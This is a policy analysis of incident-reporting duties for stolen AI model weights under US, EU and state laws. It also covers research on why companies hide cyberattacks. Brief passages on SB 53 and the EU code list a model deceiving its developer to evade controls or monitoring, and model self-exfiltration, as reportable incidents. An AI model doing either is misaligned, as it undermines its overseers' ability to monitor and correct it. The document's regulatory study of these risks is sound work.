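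Confidentiality doesn't guarantee prompt reports either. In an earlier release, the Scottish Government counted 20 NIS reports across its sectors in 2024, fewer than the 34 it later gave for health alone. Eleven of the 20 arrived more than 72 hours after the incident.

A second argument, which banks also make against public SEC filings, is that publicity can alert an intruder whom investigators are still watching. A confidential report avoids this problem and still lets the agency warn others. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official quoted by Mascellino, says that when one organization detects an intrusion, it helps protect others.

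Both arguments are strong reasons not to name a victim in the first weeks, but much weaker reasons to withhold yearly totals. Researchers and legislators need to know which attacks are common before they can decide what to defend against. Ali and Hicks found that even the health department in England did not hold data on how the ransomware gangs had got in. They recommend combining the reports in a single national source that could publish totals by sector, type of attack and method of entry. They also want any new law to give researchers access.

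Such totals would help to separate undisclosed espionage from undetected espionage. Suppose European authorities announced that companies had reported 40 thefts of trade secrets in a year, and the public knew of four. Companies would have detected at least 40 thefts, so the disclosure rate, *p*, could be no higher than 4 ÷ 40 = 10 per cent. These figures are invented, but a real total would replace a guess about *p* with an upper limit. It would not directly measure the detection rate, *d*.

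There are so few leading AI developers that if an authority announced one theft of model weights in a particular country and quarter, journalists and the spy might quickly work out which company was the victim. Ali and Hicks met a version of this problem in Northern Ireland, where the authorities at first refused to release even the number of reports. The two researchers argue that national totals would reduce the risk. An authority could protect AI companies further by counting them with other technology firms, covering a whole year and waiting another year before publishing. By then most investigations would be over, and the total would still be useful for estimating how much espionage goes undisclosed.

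## Reporting duties written for AI developers

California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law requiring developers of the most capable AI models to report serious incidents. These laws are more relevant to stolen weights than rules about investors, personal data or essential services are. But in California and New York, a developer must report stolen weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. The EU's position is less clear, because its code of practice sets a deadline for reporting stolen weights, but the law behind the code defines a reportable incident by the harm it causes.

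### California's SB 53

California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", defined as those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

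Frontier developers must report any "critical safety incident". California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines this as any of the following:

- an intruder getting into a frontier model's weights, altering them or copying them out (known as exfiltration), but only if this "results in death or bodily injury"
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
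- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Lawmakers added the condition about death or injury by amendment, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. An analysis from the California Assembly repeats the condition in the same words, so the wording is deliberate. If a foreign government copies a model's weights and studies them in secret, no one is killed or injured, so the developer has nothing to report.

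A theft is also unlikely to count as harm from a catastrophic risk. That term covers the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. A frontier model must also play a particular part in the incident, such as helping to make a biological weapon, evading its developer's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or theft without meaningful human oversight. A human spy copying files does not meet this definition. An AI agent that broke in and stole the weights by itself might, since the act includes intangible property. But the developer's lawyers could reply that the developer still has the weights, and the act does not count a fall in the company's share value as a loss of property.

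When the duty applies, the developer must report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This shorter deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, so it does not extend the duty to a theft that has not yet hurt anyone.

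The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office can share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From January 1, 2027, it must also send the legislature and governor an annual report with anonymised totals, though a total of zero would not rule out thefts that hurt nobody.

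Only the attorney general can sue a developer for failing to report. Large frontier developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the act sets no penalty for failing to do so.

Other parts of SB 53 could still make a theft harder to hide. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow it. A developer that discovers a theft can stay silent, but it takes a legal risk if it keeps assuring the public that its protections work as described.

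The act also protects whistleblowers whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. In deciding which employees qualify, it defines these incidents more widely than it does for company reporting, and includes the theft of weights that results in damage to or loss of property. These employees are protected if they go to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company with reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or is creating a catastrophic danger to the public. The protection does not cover telling a journalist. Keeping quiet about a theft that hurt nobody would not in itself break the act, so an employee who reported it might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

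Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations on the definitions that determine which models and companies the act covers. The act does not require it to review the definition of a critical safety incident, and California appears not to have changed that definition in 2026.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is now very similar to California's SB 53. The governor signed an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original provisions with definitions that match California's almost word for word. They cover unauthorised access to weights, or theft of them, only if it results in death or bodily injury.

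New York gives developers less time to report: 72 hours after they decide that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has. Developers report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The penalties are up to $1 million for a large frontier developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

These reports are confidential too, and they remain exempt from New York's freedom-of-information law even after the office passes them to another government body. From January 1, 2028, the office must give state leaders an annual report that includes anonymised totals. It will also publish a list of the large frontier developers that have registered with it, so the public will know which companies are covered but not which have reported incidents.

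The New York office can make rules to carry out the act and consider further reporting or publication requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident. This power could matter for espionage. The office probably could not remove the condition about death or injury, because that is part of the act itself, but it might be able to ask developers for other information about their security if it thought this would promote safety and transparency.

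Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI that deals with incident reporting, according to American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU AI Act puts the most demanding duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable models on the European market. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. *Article 55* requires these providers to track serious incidents and report relevant information about them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities.

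The act does not list the theft of weights as a serious incident. Under the act's definition, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, an incident or malfunction involving an AI system is serious only if it leads, even indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

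A voluntary code of practice explains how providers can meet their duties. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. Companies that have not signed the code must show the Commission that they comply in some other adequate way.

The code is more specific than the act. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies promise to report within five days if their model's involvement leads to "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks". The glossary defines this exfiltration as "access or transfer of weights or associated assets of a model" from secure storage, by the model itself or by an "unauthorised actor". The definition does not require anyone to be hurt. The first report covers what happened, any harm and what the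 company is doing about it. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

But under the code, the act's definitions prevail wherever the two conflict. A company's lawyers could therefore argue that the five-day deadline applies only to breaches that cause one of the harms in the act. They could also argue that a model has to be involved in causing the breach, which fits a model that escapes or hacks someone else better than one that a spy copies.

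The argument for reporting seems stronger. The code sets a separate reporting deadline for stolen weights, which would have little purpose if companies had to report a theft only after it harmed somebody. Its definition includes theft by an outsider, and it lists vulnerability to theft as a possible source of systemic risk. Under the code, companies should also interpret their commitments in light of the aim of assessing and reducing such risks. A theft might also count as serious harm to property under the act, although a company that still has its weights could dispute this.

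The Commission has not clearly settled the question. According to Freshfields, its draft guidance on serious incidents covers only high-risk AI systems and does not address the duty in Article 55. The Commission has published a reporting template for providers of systemic-risk models. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, lists the five-day deadline for reporting the exfiltration of weights alongside the template, and notes that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

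It is also unclear whether developers must report the theft of an unreleased model. The act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, but the code covers a model's whole lifecycle, including development, and calls for companies to protect unreleased weights. A spy would probably prefer a developer's newest model to one already on sale, so the legal basis for reporting may be weakest for the thefts that matter most to the developer.

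The duty has applied since August 2, 2025. The Commission's power to enforce it began a year later, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). The "Digital Omnibus on AI" amended the act in 2026, but the European Commission's updated text of *Article 101* still allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, far more than either state could impose for one violation. Because reports are confidential and the possible fine is so large, a company that has signed the code would probably report a theft of weights if it was sure one had happened.

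### Anthropic's proposal and the bills in Congress

Anthropic (2026) published a framework in June of that year for regulating advanced AI, written mainly for the US federal government. Its definition of a critical safety incident would include "unauthorized exfiltration of a covered model's weights", whether or not anyone was hurt. Developers would have 15 days to report the theft to a federal agency after discovering it or learning facts that would lead them to reasonably believe it had occurred. A company with poor logs might therefore have to report a probable theft that it could not prove.

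The proposal covers developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Penalties would rise with repeated violations and with the developer's global revenue.

Anthropic's definition is wider than California's for stolen weights, but it omits unauthorised access. If a spy used a model inside the developer's systems without copying it, the developer would apparently have nothing to report. The theft of training methods would not count either. Anthropic does want developers to test how well they protect "algorithmic secrets" and to tell the agency what kinds of weakness they find. But a company could report a weakness found in a test without having to report that a spy had already exploited it.

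Anthropic also wants these reports to be exempt from public records laws. Its provision on incidents would have the agency share the reports with other federal agencies and national laboratories. It would not require the agency to publish totals, which California and New York will do.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer report stolen weights? | Only if death or bodily injury results | Only if death or bodily injury results | Yes under the code, disputable under the act | Yes |
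| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 5 days | 15 days |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | A federal agency |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Would rise with global revenue |
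| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025 (fines from August 2, 2026) | None |
| Publication | Anonymised totals from 2027 | Anonymised totals from 2028 | No general duty to publish reports | Not specified |

Congress could override the state laws before they produce much information. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

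A rival House bill followed in July. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes it as potentially the first comprehensive national framework for overseeing frontier AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Apparently, none of these proposals had become law by early December.

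Anthropic opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes a federal regime at least as strong as the toughest measures in Anthropic's own framework. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and the Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule instead.

Overriding the state laws would remove few reports of espionage, because those laws require so few reports of stolen weights. The wording of any federal replacement matters more. If Congress copied the states' condition about death or injury, developers anywhere in the country could keep most thefts of weights private. If it adopted Anthropic's version, the government would learn of these thefts, though the public still might not.

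### Which developers report to the SEC

None of these AI laws requires a developer to announce a theft to the public. The SEC rule can require it, but only for companies that file regular reports with the SEC, and only some leading developers do.

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are listed in the United States and develop AI models themselves. Google DeepMind is a unit of Alphabet, so Alphabet has to consider whether a theft there is material to its investors. The Chinese company Alibaba also has shares listed in New York, but as a foreign company it has the weaker duty to repeat what it discloses elsewhere.

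OpenAI and France's Mistral AI were apparently still private in early December 2026. xAI is now part of SpaceX, so the rule covers a theft at xAI only if SpaceX has to file reports with the SEC.

Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, while Amazon and Alphabet own parts of Anthropic. The rule does not cover a break-in at a developer just because a listed company owns a stake in it. But if a spy took the developer's weights from a listed company's own cloud servers, and the intrusion was material to that company's investors, the company would have to report it.

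On June 1, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement (Form S-1) for a proposed initial public offering. It filed the statement publicly on October 26 and amended it in November. The offering had apparently not closed by early December.

Item 1.05 does not apply to Anthropic before its offering, although the company can face lawsuits if its registration statement leaves out an important past intrusion. Item 1.05 and the SEC's other regular reporting rules would apply once the registration takes effect, usually just before trading begins rather than when the sale closes. Anthropic would then have to describe in its annual reports how it manages cybersecurity risks.

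Most of Anthropic's business depends on its own models, so it would find it harder than Alphabet or Microsoft to dismiss a theft of weights as immaterial. Going public would not require it to disclose past intrusions that it had reasonably judged immaterial. If it was still investigating an intrusion when the registration took effect and later found it material, it would be safer to disclose it in a filing.

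### A worked case

Suppose hackers working for a foreign government break into an AI developer on February 1, 2027, and the developer finds out on Monday, March 1. In one version, the hackers copied the weights of a model already on sale in Europe. In the other, they copied only internal research notes. In both, they took no personal data covered by state breach laws, and nobody has been hurt.

The developer is American, has annual revenue of more than $500 million and has signed the EU's code. It is either a private company or a unit of a large listed technology company that also sells cloud computing in Europe. The table shows whom it, or its parent company, would have to tell.

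| Rule | Private company, weights | Private company, notes | Unit of listed giant, weights | Unit of listed giant, notes | Would the public learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC rule | Nobody | Nobody | Investors, if material | Investors, if material (unlikely) | Yes, if the parent files |
| State breach laws | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | No |
| NIS2 | National authority, if the developer counts as a cloud provider | National authority, if the developer counts as a cloud provider | National authority, probably | National authority, probably | Not normally |
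| SB 53 | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | No |
| RAISE Act | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | No |
| EU AI Act and code | AI Office, probably | Probably nobody | AI Office, probably | Probably nobody | Not normally |

The hackers went unnoticed for a month, but the developer has not missed any deadline, because no deadline starts before the developer discovers the theft. None of these rules requires the private company to tell an American authority about either theft.

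If the weights were stolen, the developer should probably report to the AI Office by March 6. The code applies less clearly to the notes. They might count as "associated assets" of a model, a phrase the code does not define, but general discussions of what to try next probably would not.

NIS2 treats the two thefts alike because both research notes and weights can be trade secrets. If the private developer counts as a cloud provider and is reasonably certain of the theft on March 1, it must send an early warning by March 2 and a fuller notification by March 4. The listed giant is more clearly covered because it sells cloud computing. Either company might argue that the secrets belong to an American parent rather than to the European subsidiary that NIS2 regulates. If that argument succeeded, the private company might not have to tell anyone about the stolen notes.

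The large listed company must also decide whether the theft is material to its investors. If it decides on Monday, March 15 that the theft is material, it must make a public filing by Friday, March 19. If it decides that the theft is immaterial, which is more likely for the notes than for the weights, it files nothing under Item 1.05.

Under Anthropic's proposed definition, both companies would have to tell a federal agency about the stolen weights by March 16, but they would still not have to report the notes.

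The duties under the state laws could also arise later. Suppose that in September 2027 the foreign government uses the stolen model to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. If investigators show that the attackers used the copied weights, the theft has arguably resulted in a death. The developer would then have 72 hours to report to New York and 15 days to report to California, probably counted from when it learned of the connection. Investigators might never find the connection, because they cannot always tell from an attack which model the attackers used. Even if they did, both reports would be confidential, and the states would include the theft in their anonymised totals.

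## Why companies keep detected intrusions private, and how often

Few rules force a company to announce a theft of research, so its executives usually decide whether to disclose it. They can roughly predict how much disclosure would hurt the company, while staying silent may do it no harm unless the theft becomes public another way.

### What disclosure costs

Amir, Levi and Livne note in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (2018) that lawsuits follow almost every data breach that becomes public in the United States. OpenAI's announcement of the Mixpanel incident led to a lawsuit. Companies that stay silent usually argue that the attack was immaterial. In their CLS Blue Sky Blog summary, *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, the researchers suggest that the true reason is probably fear of lawsuits.

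Bad news can also lower the share price, which matters to executives who own a lot of shares. Amir and colleagues divided companies by how much stock and how many options their top five executives held, relative to salary. Companies above the median hid 33 per cent of attacks, compared with 23 per cent for the others. The same researchers found in a follow-up study, described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Insider Trading and Disclosure*, that top officers at companies that hid attacks sold shares before investors found out. They found no significant insider trading before companies disclosed attacks themselves.

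Companies also worry about fines, damage to their reputation and lost customers, according to a Bitdefender executive quoted in *Why Are So Many Security Professionals Keeping Breaches Quiet?* (Sussman, 2026). An AI developer may have more to lose than most companies. Its customers send it confidential documents, and it may be raising money or assuring governments that it can keep dangerous models secure. News that its model weights had been stolen would hurt its standing with customers, investors and governments.

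Security staff sometimes keep an intrusion to themselves, so executives never decide whether to disclose it and nobody assesses whether it is material. The security firm VikingCloud surveyed 200 senior cybersecurity staff in 2025, and 48 per cent admitted not telling their board and top executives about a material incident in the past year, according to IT Brew's *Nearly half of cyber leaders claim they’ve hidden a material cybersecurity incident* (2025). Their main reasons were fear of financial or reputational harm (44 per cent) and fear that their bosses would punish them (40 per cent), Cybersecurity Dive reports. Legal experts quoted in SC Media's *Survey finds half of cyber leaders withhold breach reports* warned that the survey was narrow and did not show whether the SEC rule applied to the respondents' companies.

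Police may also ask a victim to stay quiet while they investigate, but this seems to explain few long silences. Amir and colleagues found no such request in the 47 hidden attacks they studied, and police have less reason to want secrecy once an investigation ends.

### Lawyers in charge of the investigation

Companies that suspect an intrusion increasingly call a lawyer first, according to *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response Undermine Cybersecurity?* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2022). The lawyer, sometimes called a "breach coach", then coordinates everyone else, including the technical investigators. Insurers encourage this arrangement. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), based on interviews with 69 experts, found that cyber insurers send work to a small number of investigation firms and appoint lawyers to direct them.

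Companies put lawyers in charge of the investigation partly to keep the findings out of court. In US law, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. Work-product immunity protects material that a party prepares for a lawsuit. If either covers the investigators' report, people suing the company normally cannot obtain it.

Courts have to decide whether a report served a legal purpose or an ordinary business one. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) lists the factors they weigh, including whether outside lawyers hired and supervised the investigators, who paid the investigators, what the report contains and who else has seen it. A report that the company's own engineers use to repair the network is therefore harder to keep privileged. Greenberg Traurig's *Cyber Incident Response* advises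 companies to consider hiring investigators through their lawyers, under a three-party agreement, to help preserve privilege.

Privilege protects communications rather than the underlying facts, so a company must still notify customers whose records were stolen if the law requires it. But the precautions that lawyers take to preserve privilege can make it easier to keep an intrusion private when the law does not require disclosure. Woods and colleagues found that lawyers often advise investigators not to write formal reports and restrict access to any documents that exist. Fewer people then know what happened, and a potential leaker has less to show a journalist. Executives may also have to decide whether the intrusion is material with little written evidence.

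These precautions may not work. The Volokh Conspiracy's *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* describes the lawyers' battle to keep forensic reports privileged as "frequently losing". Those losses could make the problem worse, because a lawyer who doubts that a report will stay private has more reason to stop anyone from writing it.

### The risks of staying silent

An intrusion that a company hides can still become public, as OpenAI's 2023 intrusion did. Of the 276 attacks that Amir and colleagues studied, outsiders exposed 133 that companies had either hidden or called immaterial.

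Some criminal gangs make it riskier to keep an intrusion private by threatening to expose victims who don't pay. But Sussman also describes attackers who make it easier by contacting the IT team discreetly and offering confidentiality as part of the deal.

The law also gives employees some reason to come forward. The SEC can pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million, and California's SB 53 protects some employees of AI developers. Executives who conceal a breach can face prosecution. In 2022 a US jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing a federal investigation by concealing a 2016 breach of customer and driver data. But in that case an agency was already investigating Uber's security. An executive faces much less legal risk for keeping a theft of research quiet when no law requires a report and no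 official has asked.

Whether a company saves money by hiding an attack depends partly on the chance of exposure. Suppose disclosing the attack would cost $20 million. If the company hides it and an outsider exposes it, the company pays the same $20 million plus another $60 million in penalties and lost trust. If *r* is the chance of exposure, silence has an expected cost of *r* × $80 million, which is less than $20 million whenever *r* is below 25 per cent.

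These figures are invented, but a company whose customer data is already for sale might well estimate *r* at above 25 per cent, while one whose research memos went to a foreign intelligence agency might estimate it at 1 per cent. For the second company, the extra cost of exposure would have to reach almost $2 billion before disclosure became cheaper.

### Why investors don't punish silence more

Investors know that companies prefer to hide bad news, so they might assume the worst about any company that stays silent. Under some conditions, this would force every company to disclose. Suppose investors knew that every company had suffered an attack, with losses spread evenly between 0 and 1 (the worst possible). If every company stayed silent, investors would expect each to have lost 0.5. Companies with losses below 0.5 would then disclose them to raise their share price. The average loss among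 the silent companies would rise to 0.75, so those with losses below 0.75 would disclose too. This would continue until no company gained by staying silent. Smith calls this process "unravelling" in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, explained that companies can often withhold bad news because investors don't know whether a silent company has any news to hide. A company that has suffered a serious attack can therefore look the same to investors as one that has suffered none.

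Amir and colleagues apply this idea to cyberattacks. In a simple version of their model, investors believe a company has been attacked with probability *q*. A company that has not been attacked loses nothing but cannot prove that there was no attack. If there was an attack, the manager knows the loss, can disclose it truthfully or say nothing, and wants the highest possible share price today. If investors expect a silent company to have lost *t*, the manager will disclose any loss smaller than *t*, because investors would otherwise assume a larger one, and hide any loss larger than *t*.

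To find *t*, start with the companies that stay silent. A share 1 − *q* had no attack. A further share *q*(1 − *t*) had an attack with a loss above *t*. Together they make up

(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *t*) = 1 − *qt*

of all companies. The hidden losses are spread evenly between *t* and 1, so they average (1 + *t*)/2. The expected loss at a silent company is the total hidden loss divided by the share of silent companies:

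*t* = [*q*(1 − *t*) × (1 + *t*)/2] ÷ (1 − *qt*)

Multiplying both sides by 2(1 − *qt*) gives 2*t* − 2*qt*² = *q* − *qt*². Moving the *q* terms to one side gives 2*t* = *q*(1 + *t*²), so

*q* = 2*t* / (1 + *t*²)

Because losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, *t* is also the share of attacks that companies disclose. The table shows what happens among 1,000 companies.

| Chance of an attack (*q*) | Share of attacks disclosed (*t*) | Attacks disclosed | Attacks hidden |
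|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 5 | 95 |
| 0.4 | 21% | 83 | 317 |
| 0.8 | 50% | 400 | 400 |
| 1.0 | 100% | 1,000 | 0 |

When investors consider attacks unlikely, companies disclose only the mildest ones, which may reinforce investors' belief that attacks are rare. This may be happening with espionage against AI companies, because so few cases are public that investors have little reason to suspect a particular company of hiding one. If a government published totals showing that such thefts were common, investors' estimate of the probability of an attack (*q*) would rise, and the model predicts that companies would disclose more.

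Lawsuits make the result more extreme because they add a cost to disclosure. Smith also covers models that include such a cost. If disclosure costs *c*, measured on the same scale as the losses, and no company discloses, investors expect an average loss of *q*/2 from each. Even a company with almost no loss will stay silent if *c* is at least *q*/2. At *q* = 0.1, a cost of 0.05, or one twentieth of the worst possible loss, is enough to end voluntary disclosure.

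The model assumes that managers care only about today's share price and face no penalty for silence. Smith points out that managers disclose bad news more often than such models can explain, perhaps because they worry about lawsuits or want a reputation for honesty. Many AI developers also have no public share price, although they do want money from investors.

In a later model, presented in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye found that companies withhold less when investors are more likely to learn that there is news. But if investors expect hidden attacks to leak, they may take continued silence as a sign that nothing happened, which benefits companies whose attacks stay secret.

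### Hidden attacks that outsiders exposed

Amir and colleagues tested the theory on 276 attacks at 156 US listed companies between 2010 and 2015. They combined a commercial database, AuditAnalytics, with the volunteer-run VERIS Community Database and checked the dates against news reports and company filings. They counted an attack as hidden if an outsider discovered it after the company had known about it for at least two days without disclosing it. In many cases the company later gave the date it had learned of the attack.

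The researchers measured how each company's shares moved, relative to the market, from the day before the news.

| How the attack became public | Attacks | Share price after 3 trading days | After 30 trading days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company disclosed it | 143 | −0.33% | −0.72% |
| Company hid it, and an outsider exposed it | 47 | −1.47% | −3.56% |
| Outsider exposed it, and the company treated it as immaterial | 86 | +0.27% | +0.95% |

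Hidden attacks were followed by a much larger fall, which fits the prediction that companies disclose mild attacks and hide severe ones. Hidden attacks also scored somewhat higher on a separate severity index based on the type and amount of data stolen.

The researchers then estimated how suspicious investors must be before a company discloses an attack. If disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and some threshold, the threshold is twice their average, or 2 × 0.72 = 1.44 per cent. Dividing this by the average hidden loss of 3.56 per cent gives about 40 per cent. They conclude that managers disclose an attack only when investors already see at least a 40 per cent chance that one has occurred.

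In the simple model above, the same price falls would imply a worst possible loss of 5.68 per cent of a company's value, because the average of 1.44 and 5.68 is 3.56. Companies would then disclose only about a quarter of attacks (1.44 ÷ 5.68) and hide the rest, so the 40 per cent figure should not be read as the share of attacks they hide.

Neither estimate is precise. The 0.72 per cent fall is not statistically distinguishable from zero, so the threshold could be much lower. The 40 per cent estimate rises to 45 per cent using share prices over three days instead of 30, and to 69 per cent using the companies' own estimates of the damage, which exist for only 32 of the disclosed and hidden attacks. Without assuming that losses are evenly spread, the researchers put the minimum at 20 per cent.

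The larger fall in share price may also partly reflect investors' anger at the concealment rather than damage from the attack. Among companies that published a damage estimate, those that had hidden an attack lost about 2.3 percentage points more over three days than the damage explained. But the evidence for this penalty is weak, and the penalty disappeared when the researchers used differences between state laws to separate the effect of hiding an attack from the effect of its severity.

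A more basic problem is that the study could include attacks that companies withheld only if they later became public. The researchers tried to correct for this with figures from Verizon's annual breach reports, which include anonymous cases from more than 70 security firms and other organisations. They estimated that about 38 per cent of attacks in the information industry were publicly known, about eight times the average across industries, which implies an average of roughly 5 per cent. The correction barely changed the main results, but it adjusts only for industry, so it cannot show whether the attacks that stayed secret were of a different kind.

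For espionage, they probably were. About three quarters of the attacks in the sample exposed confidential information such as card details, medical records or passwords, and customers and banks often notice when criminals misuse these. Card companies helped expose a breach at the retailer Target about three weeks after it happened. If a foreign agency reads an AI developer's research, nobody outside the company is likely to notice in this way.

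The companies that hid attacks also had fewer analysts following them and more weaknesses in their financial controls than those that disclosed attacks. Only 9 per cent of them were in high-tech industries, compared with 22 per cent of those that disclosed. Technology companies may be more open, perhaps because they face more lawsuits, or they may find attacks before an outsider does.

All these attacks happened long before the 2023 SEC rule, so the study cannot show how companies behave now. It does offer some evidence that clear legal duties discourage companies from hiding attacks. Companies incorporated in states that required notice of some breaches to the attorney general hid 11.8 per cent of attacks, compared with 19 per cent for companies incorporated elsewhere. The SEC rule leaves much more to a company's judgement than these state laws, and the number of incident filings does not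 seem to have risen since the rule took effect.

### Comparing insurance claims with public records

A company may tell its insurer about an attack it hides from everyone else, because it wants the insurer to pay. *Modeling Under-Reporting in Cyber Incidents* (Sangari, Dallal and Whitman, 2022) therefore uses insurance claims to estimate how many incidents public databases miss. Its data cover more than 30,000 US cyber insurance policies and more than 100,000 publicly reported US incidents.

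For companies of a given revenue, they divided the rate at which insured companies made claims by the rate at which companies appeared in the public data. If two in every 100 insured companies made a claim and one in every 5,000 companies had a public incident, the ratio would be 0.02 ÷ 0.0002 = 100, so about 1 per cent of incidents would be public.

The researchers found a ratio of roughly 100 for the smallest companies and close to one for the largest. They estimated that public databases contain about 3 per cent of incidents across all companies. Most US companies are very small, so this average mainly describes small businesses and is a poor guide to Microsoft or Google. The 3 per cent estimate may also be too low, because the researchers' list of companies contained far more tiny businesses than the US census does.

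Ransomware was more under-reported than hacking, probably because notification laws often apply to stolen personal data but not to encrypted files. An attack that is obvious to the victim is therefore not always more likely to become public than a stealthy one. If a small company recovers quickly from ransomware, the public may never hear of it.

Outsiders cannot easily check the results because the data are private. One author worked for Verisk, which supplies data to insurers. In one test, the ratio fell below one for companies with revenue above $100 million, so public incidents were more common than claims. That would be impossible if claims were a complete count. The researchers thought this was probably a statistical anomaly, but large companies may also pay for smaller incidents themselves without making a claim.

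Insurance claims are an especially poor measure of how often espionage happens. Insurers mainly pay for costs a company can document, such as restoring systems, notifying customers, lost business during an outage, and lawsuits. When research is stolen, the only such cost may be the investigation, and that may be less than the deductible. Policies often don't cover the lost value of intellectual property, which is hard to measure. A company that wants secrecy also has a reason not to describe the theft to an insurer, and it cannot claim for an intrusion it never found.

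The ratio near one for large companies therefore does not mean that they disclose nearly all espionage. Suppose a group of large companies detects 10 thefts of customer data and 20 thefts of research. They file claims for all the data thefts and disclose them, but do neither for the research thefts. The ratio of claims to public incidents is exactly one, but the public has learned of only a third of the thefts.

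### What the FBI found inside Hive

Investigators can count victims more accurately from the attacker's own records. The FBI got into the Hive ransomware gang's networks in late July 2022 and secretly gave victims the keys to unlock their files. When the US Justice Department announced the operation in January 2023, it said Hive had more than 1,500 victims in over 80 countries. FBI director Christopher Wray estimated that only about 20 per cent of the victims during the operation had reported the attack to law enforcement, according to Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023).

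This figure is more reliable than most because the FBI did not depend on victims to learn of the attacks. Ransomware victims receive a ransom demand, so almost all of them must have known they had been attacked. Those who did not report chose not to, although some may have contacted another agency instead. They could have told the police without telling the public, so the Hive case suggests that being able to report confidentially is not enough to persuade most victims to do so. The comparison of Britain's 30 NIS reports with 89 serious incidents is much rougher, but it also suggests that only a minority of incidents are reported.

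The 20 per cent figure measures reports to police, so it is not an estimate of *p*. It also may not apply to espionage. Axios reported that most of Hive's victims were American schools, hospitals and other critical infrastructure organisations, and some ransomware victims may avoid the police because they want to pay quickly. An AI company that suspects a foreign government has more reason to want the FBI's help. But OpenAI did not tell the FBI about its 2023 intrusion, so it is far from certain that such a company would report one.

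### Staff told to keep quiet

The best recent survey of concealment comes from Bitdefender, which sells security products. According to its *AI Risks, Breach Suppression, and Data Sovereignty Emerge as Defining Themes* (2026), 55.2 per cent of respondents who had experienced an incident in the past year said they had been told to keep it confidential even though they believed the authorities should know. In the United States, the figure was 68.6 per cent. The research firm Censuswide questioned 1,201 IT and security staff between April and June 2026, at companies with at least 500 employees in France, Germany, Italy, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

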